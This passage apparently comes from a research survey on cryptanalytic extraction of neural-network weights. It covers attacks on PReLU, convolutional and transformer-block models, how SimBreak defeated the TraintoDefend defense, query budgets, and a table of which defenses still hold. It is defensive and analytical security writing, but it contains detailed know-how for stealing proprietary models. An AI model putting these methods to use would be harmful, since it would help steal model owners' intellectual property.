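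Normalization can also keep a neuron from switching. Modern language models use *RMSNorm*, which rescales a vector of d numbers so that its length stays below √d. If a neuron's switching boundary lies farther than √d from the origin, no input reaches that boundary. Zheng and colleagues note that an attacker cannot use the model's outputs to distinguish such neurons from one another.

### Layers wider than their input

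Wide layers used to make signs hard to find, but later methods solved much of that problem. In 2025, Chen, Dong and colleagues found that width can also make the weights themselves hard to recover, because attacks based on second differences do not work on *highly expansive* networks, whose layers are much wider than the input.

Suppose 10 inputs feed 40 neurons, and 20 of those neurons are on at a critical point of a neuron in the next layer. The attacker can change the input in only 10 independent ways, so the 20 outputs can also vary in at most 10 independent ways. The critical point therefore gives 10 equations for 20 unknown weights.

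Several critical points of the same neuron could supply the missing equations. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues combined points this way in their eight-layer attack, but the networks they attacked had 784 or 3,072 inputs and only 8 or 16 neurons per layer. In a highly expansive network, the attacker would have to combine many more points and know in advance that they belong to the same neuron. Chen and colleagues described this problem as open.

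### Activation functions other than ReLU

*PReLU* multiplies negative sums by a slope learned in training, instead of replacing them with zero. The slope of the output still changes where the sum is zero, so second differences still reveal the signature. The sign test fails because it relies on the neuron having no effect on one side, and a PReLU neuron affects the output on both.

In the small network, the sign test for the first neuron starts at (1, 1, 0) and moves by (1, 0, −1) in both directions. With ReLU, the output rises from −5.5 to 0.5 in one direction and stays at −5.5 in the other. If the first neuron used PReLU with a slope of 0.25, the output would fall to −7 in the second direction. The changes would then be 6 and −1.5, and dividing the size of the second by the first gives the slope, 0.25. The positive side is the steeper one as long as the slope is below 1.

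The first of Chen and colleagues' two methods likewise compares the network on both sides of a boundary and finds the sign and the slope together. They assume slopes between 0 and 1, which covers nearly all trained PReLU networks. Without that assumption, a slope of 4 with the sign reversed would look the same as a slope of 0.25.

The attack was also tested with only the top few probabilities instead of raw scores. The number of probabilities returned made no significant difference, so hiding the scores of unlikely classes offers little protection.

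Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, extended extraction to four more functions, both with raw outputs and with labels alone:

- Leaky ReLU, which has a small fixed slope for negative sums
- HardTanh, which is flat below −1 and above 1
- ELU, which follows an exponential curve for negative sums
- the step function, which jumps between two values

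Researchers have suggested that mixing activation functions within one network may make it harder to extract. A smooth function such as sigmoid has no abrupt change in slope for an attack to search for, but Expand-and-Cluster still recovers small sigmoid networks by first training oversized copies.

### Secret architectures and convolutional networks

Keeping the architecture secret also helps less than it once did. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, regard recovering the architecture as a solved problem for fully connected networks, where the attacker only has to find the width of each layer. Convolutional networks have more details for the attacker to find, such as the size of the filters and how far they move at each step.

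The recovered weights reveal these details. Take a row of six pixels and a filter with the weights (2, −1, 3). Each neuron applies the filter at one position, so two neighboring neurons have the signatures

(2, −1, 3, 0, 0, 0)

(0, 2, −1, 3, 0, 0)

The three nonzero entries show the filter's size, and the shift between rows shows that the filter moves one pixel at a time. The number of distinct filters gives the number of channels.

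*Max pooling* keeps only the largest value in each small group of neurons, which complicates the attack by adding a crease to the output wherever two neurons in a group tie for the largest value. Second differences at such a point give the difference between the two neurons' rows, which is (2, −3, 4, −3, 0, 0) in the example. This looks like a filter of size four until the attacker recognizes it as the difference between two shifted copies of the same filter. The attacker can then use these points to learn which neurons the network pools together.

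Liu, Ma and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested, from either raw outputs or labels, with only a few more queries than attacks that are given the architecture. They rely on other attacks to recover the weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides a weight-recovery attack that needs only labels, for networks that average each group of values instead of taking the largest. *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time.

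### A whole transformer block

Language models are built from *transformer blocks*. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, a small network with one hidden layer. Until recently, attackers had recovered only the output layer of such a model. In December 2026, Zheng and colleagues recovered a complete block with up to about one million parameters.

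The feed-forward part is hard to isolate because its input comes from the attention part, which is also unknown. The attack separates the two with a prompt whose last token is all zeros. The last token determines how much weight each of the others gets, and a token of zeros weights them all equally. If q of ℓ tokens are copies of the same vector and the rest are zero, the attention part returns q/ℓ times a fixed linear function of that vector. The attacker can recover this function by varying q, then recover the feed-forward part, and then the separate attention heads. A final round of fitting adjusts all the parameters together.

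The attack works at 16 bits, where the small-step methods fail. The table shows the largest relative error on new inputs.

| Arithmetic | Largest relative error |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.0000000000002% |
| 32-bit | 0.00005% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.1% |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 0.8% |

Extracting the largest blocks took fewer than 500,000 queries, or less than half a query per parameter, because each answer contains 256 numbers. Qaiss and colleagues had ruled out query-based attacks for their own image classifiers, partly because those attacks needed 64-bit models. That reason no longer holds in general, at least for 16-bit arithmetic.

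The result is still far from an attack on a deployed language model. The attacker submits arbitrary vectors as tokens and reads the block's output directly, whereas a commercial service accepts words and passes them through dozens of blocks before returning anything. The blocks in the experiments were also synthetic and had no positional encoding, which a normal transformer uses to represent word order. According to Zheng and colleagues, a concurrent attack by Lin and colleagues handles several blocks at once, but it has only been tried on small synthetic models and needs 128-bit arithmetic and the final vectors at every position.

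### Training neurons to resemble one another

The measures above change what the attacker sees. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, instead changed the network itself, in what they call the first defense against direct recovery. Their method, TraintoDefend, adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum runs over pairs of neurons in the same layer, and wᵢ and wⱼ are their incoming weights. The penalty makes these weights more similar. The reasoning is that if two neurons switch at the same inputs, a jump in slope mixes their weights and the attacker cannot separate them.

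The defense adds no overhead when the network is in use and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Kurian and Aysu tested it against the attack by Foerster and colleagues, which extracted the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours but did not extract the protected ones within 48 hours. Kurian and Aysu acknowledged that the defense does not improve theoretical security, but argued that it makes the search much harder in practice.

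The reasoning has a gap even in its simplest case, where two neurons have the same weights and bias. Kurian and Aysu describe the resulting signature as incorrect, but their formula reduces to the correct one when the weights are equal. Suppose both neurons have weights (2, −1), with outgoing weights of 3 and 4. The slope jumps by (14, −7), which gives the correct signature, (1, −0.5). The attacker sees one neuron with an outgoing weight of 7, and a copy with that neuron in place of the two is functionally equivalent to the original.

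### How SimBreak undid the defense

If the two neurons are merely similar, a short enough step separates them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, give the exact condition. A step of length ε from one neuron's critical point also crosses another neuron's boundary only if

|z| < ε|r|

where z is the other neuron's sum at that point and r is the rate at which the sum changes along the step. If z is 0.01 and r is 2, any step shorter than 0.005 is safe.

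Tests on six protected digit classifiers used 1,571 directions at each critical point. No step of about 0.00003 or shorter crossed two boundaries in the first layer. With steps of 0.0001, 15 out of 301,632 did so in one network and none did in the other five. The measurements were therefore clean, and the information was still present.

The attack had failed at the next stage, when it sorted the measurements by neuron. The original program divides each signature by one of its entries and counts how many entries then agree, including the one it divided by. With 784 inputs, it assigns two measurements to the same neuron if at least ten entries agree, however much the others differ. Unprotected neurons rarely agree on ten entries by chance, but neurons trained to be similar often do. The entries most likely to agree are for pixels that are blank in every digit, where the penalty can equalize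 the weights without affecting accuracy.

One false match can join two whole groups. In the four protected networks with two hidden layers, the program made between 83 and 50,074 false matches and mixed up every neuron in the first layer. It made no false matches in unprotected networks of the same sizes.

Wu and colleagues replaced only this sorting rule. Their method, SimBreak, looks for a single scale factor that makes one signature match the other as closely as possible across all entries, and measures what is left over. For example, consider these two measurements from a layer with six inputs:

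(1, 2, −1, 3, 0.5, 4)

(1, 2, −1, 3, −2, 1)

The old rule requires four agreeing entries for a layer of this size, so it treats the two vectors as the same neuron. The best scale factor, 0.9, leaves a difference equal to 69% of the first vector's length, so SimBreak keeps them apart. Two measurements of the same neuron would leave almost no difference. SimBreak also checks that the biases match under the same scale factor, which distinguishes neurons with parallel boundaries.

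The new rule raised the share of first-layer signatures recovered from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with relative errors of at most 0.00002%. The defense had made one program fail without hiding the weights, and running that program for 48 hours could not have shown that the weights were still recoverable.

Wu and colleagues' experiment stopped at the first layer's signatures, without recovering signs, deeper layers or a complete copy. Similar neurons could still make signs hard to recover, since Foerster and colleagues found that the neuron wiggle often points to the wrong sign when neurons in a layer are close to one another. The exact sign test should work in principle because these networks have far fewer first-layer neurons than inputs, but nearly parallel rows make its equations sensitive to small errors.

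Similar neurons might also be a more useful defense when combined with rounding, because they force the attacker to take short steps while rounded answers require long ones. With steps of 0.001, up to 3.4% of Wu and colleagues' measurements crossed more than one boundary. Neither paper tests the two defenses together.

### Query limits and suspicious inputs

A service can also limit how many queries a customer sends. The table shows how long some of the attacks described earlier would take at ten queries per second.

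| Attack | Queries | Time at 10 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier, 94% fidelity | 4,000 | 7 minutes |
| Direct recovery from logits, one hidden layer, 100,000 parameters | 3 million | 3.5 days |
| Trained copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier, 99% fidelity | 50 million | 58 days |
| Direct recovery from logits, eight hidden layers | 300 million | 11 months |
| Direct recovery from labels, four hidden layers | 5.3 billion | 17 years |
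| Direct recovery from labels, six hidden layers | 106 billion | 336 years |

Returning only labels is therefore a much stronger defense when combined with a rate limit. Rounding the scores also increases the number of queries an attack needs. On the network with 80 inputs, Noman and colleagues' adaptive attack needed 7.7 million queries with fine rounding and 12.2 million with rounding close to the coarsest it could handle.

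Rate limits work only if the service can tell which accounts belong to the same customer. Anthropic's report on distillation described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each sent ten queries per second, together they could submit 106 billion queries in about five days. Unless the provider noticed that the accounts were connected, the remaining obstacle would be the price of the queries.

The inputs are a clearer sign of direct recovery. An attacker who trains a copy can submit ordinary photographs, like any other customer, but direct recovery needs points on random lines, which resemble noise and often lie outside the range of real pixels. It then needs thousands of inputs that differ only in later decimal places. A service could look for these near-duplicates, or make them impossible by accepting only standard image files, in which each pixel has 256 levels. The smallest step is then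 about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, hundreds of times larger than the steps in the original attack.

There is little evidence on how well detection works against direct recovery. Noman and colleagues recommend combining rounding with rate limits or query audits because their attack is conspicuous, but they did not test this. Wu and colleagues exclude query filtering and access monitoring from their study. An attacker who knows about a detector might spread the near-duplicate queries over many accounts or hide them among ordinary queries. The wide windows of the adaptive attack already produce fewer near-duplicates.

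### Where each condition stands

| Condition | Stage affected | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | Finding critical points, measuring weights | Stops small-step attacks; a fitting attack recovered single transformer blocks |
| Finely rounded scores | Finding critical points, measuring weights | Overcome on small networks, with approximate copies |
| Coarsely rounded scores | Finding critical points, measuring weights | Stopped the attack on most small networks tested; no general safe level |
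| Only the top few probabilities | Reading logits | Overcome for PReLU networks |
| Labels only | Finding critical points | Overcome for small networks, with billions of queries |
| Neurons that never switch | Finding critical points | Individual weights stay hidden; the attacker can recover their joint effect |
| Layers much wider than the input | Solving for weights in the next layer | Open |
| Activation functions other than ReLU | Mainly finding signs | Overcome for PReLU, Leaky ReLU, HardTanh, ELU and step functions |
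| Secret architecture | Setting up the equations | Overcome for fully connected networks and the convolutional networks tested |
| Max or average pooling | Measuring weights | Overcome |
| Transformer blocks | All stages | Overcome for synthetic blocks with direct access, not for deployed language models |
| Neurons trained to be similar | Grouping measurements | Overcome for first-layer signatures; signs and deeper layers untested |
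| Ordinary pictures or words only | Finding critical points, measuring weights | Blocks the usual direct attacks but not training |
| Rate limits and query detection | Collecting answers | Limits raise time and cost; detection of direct recovery largely untested |
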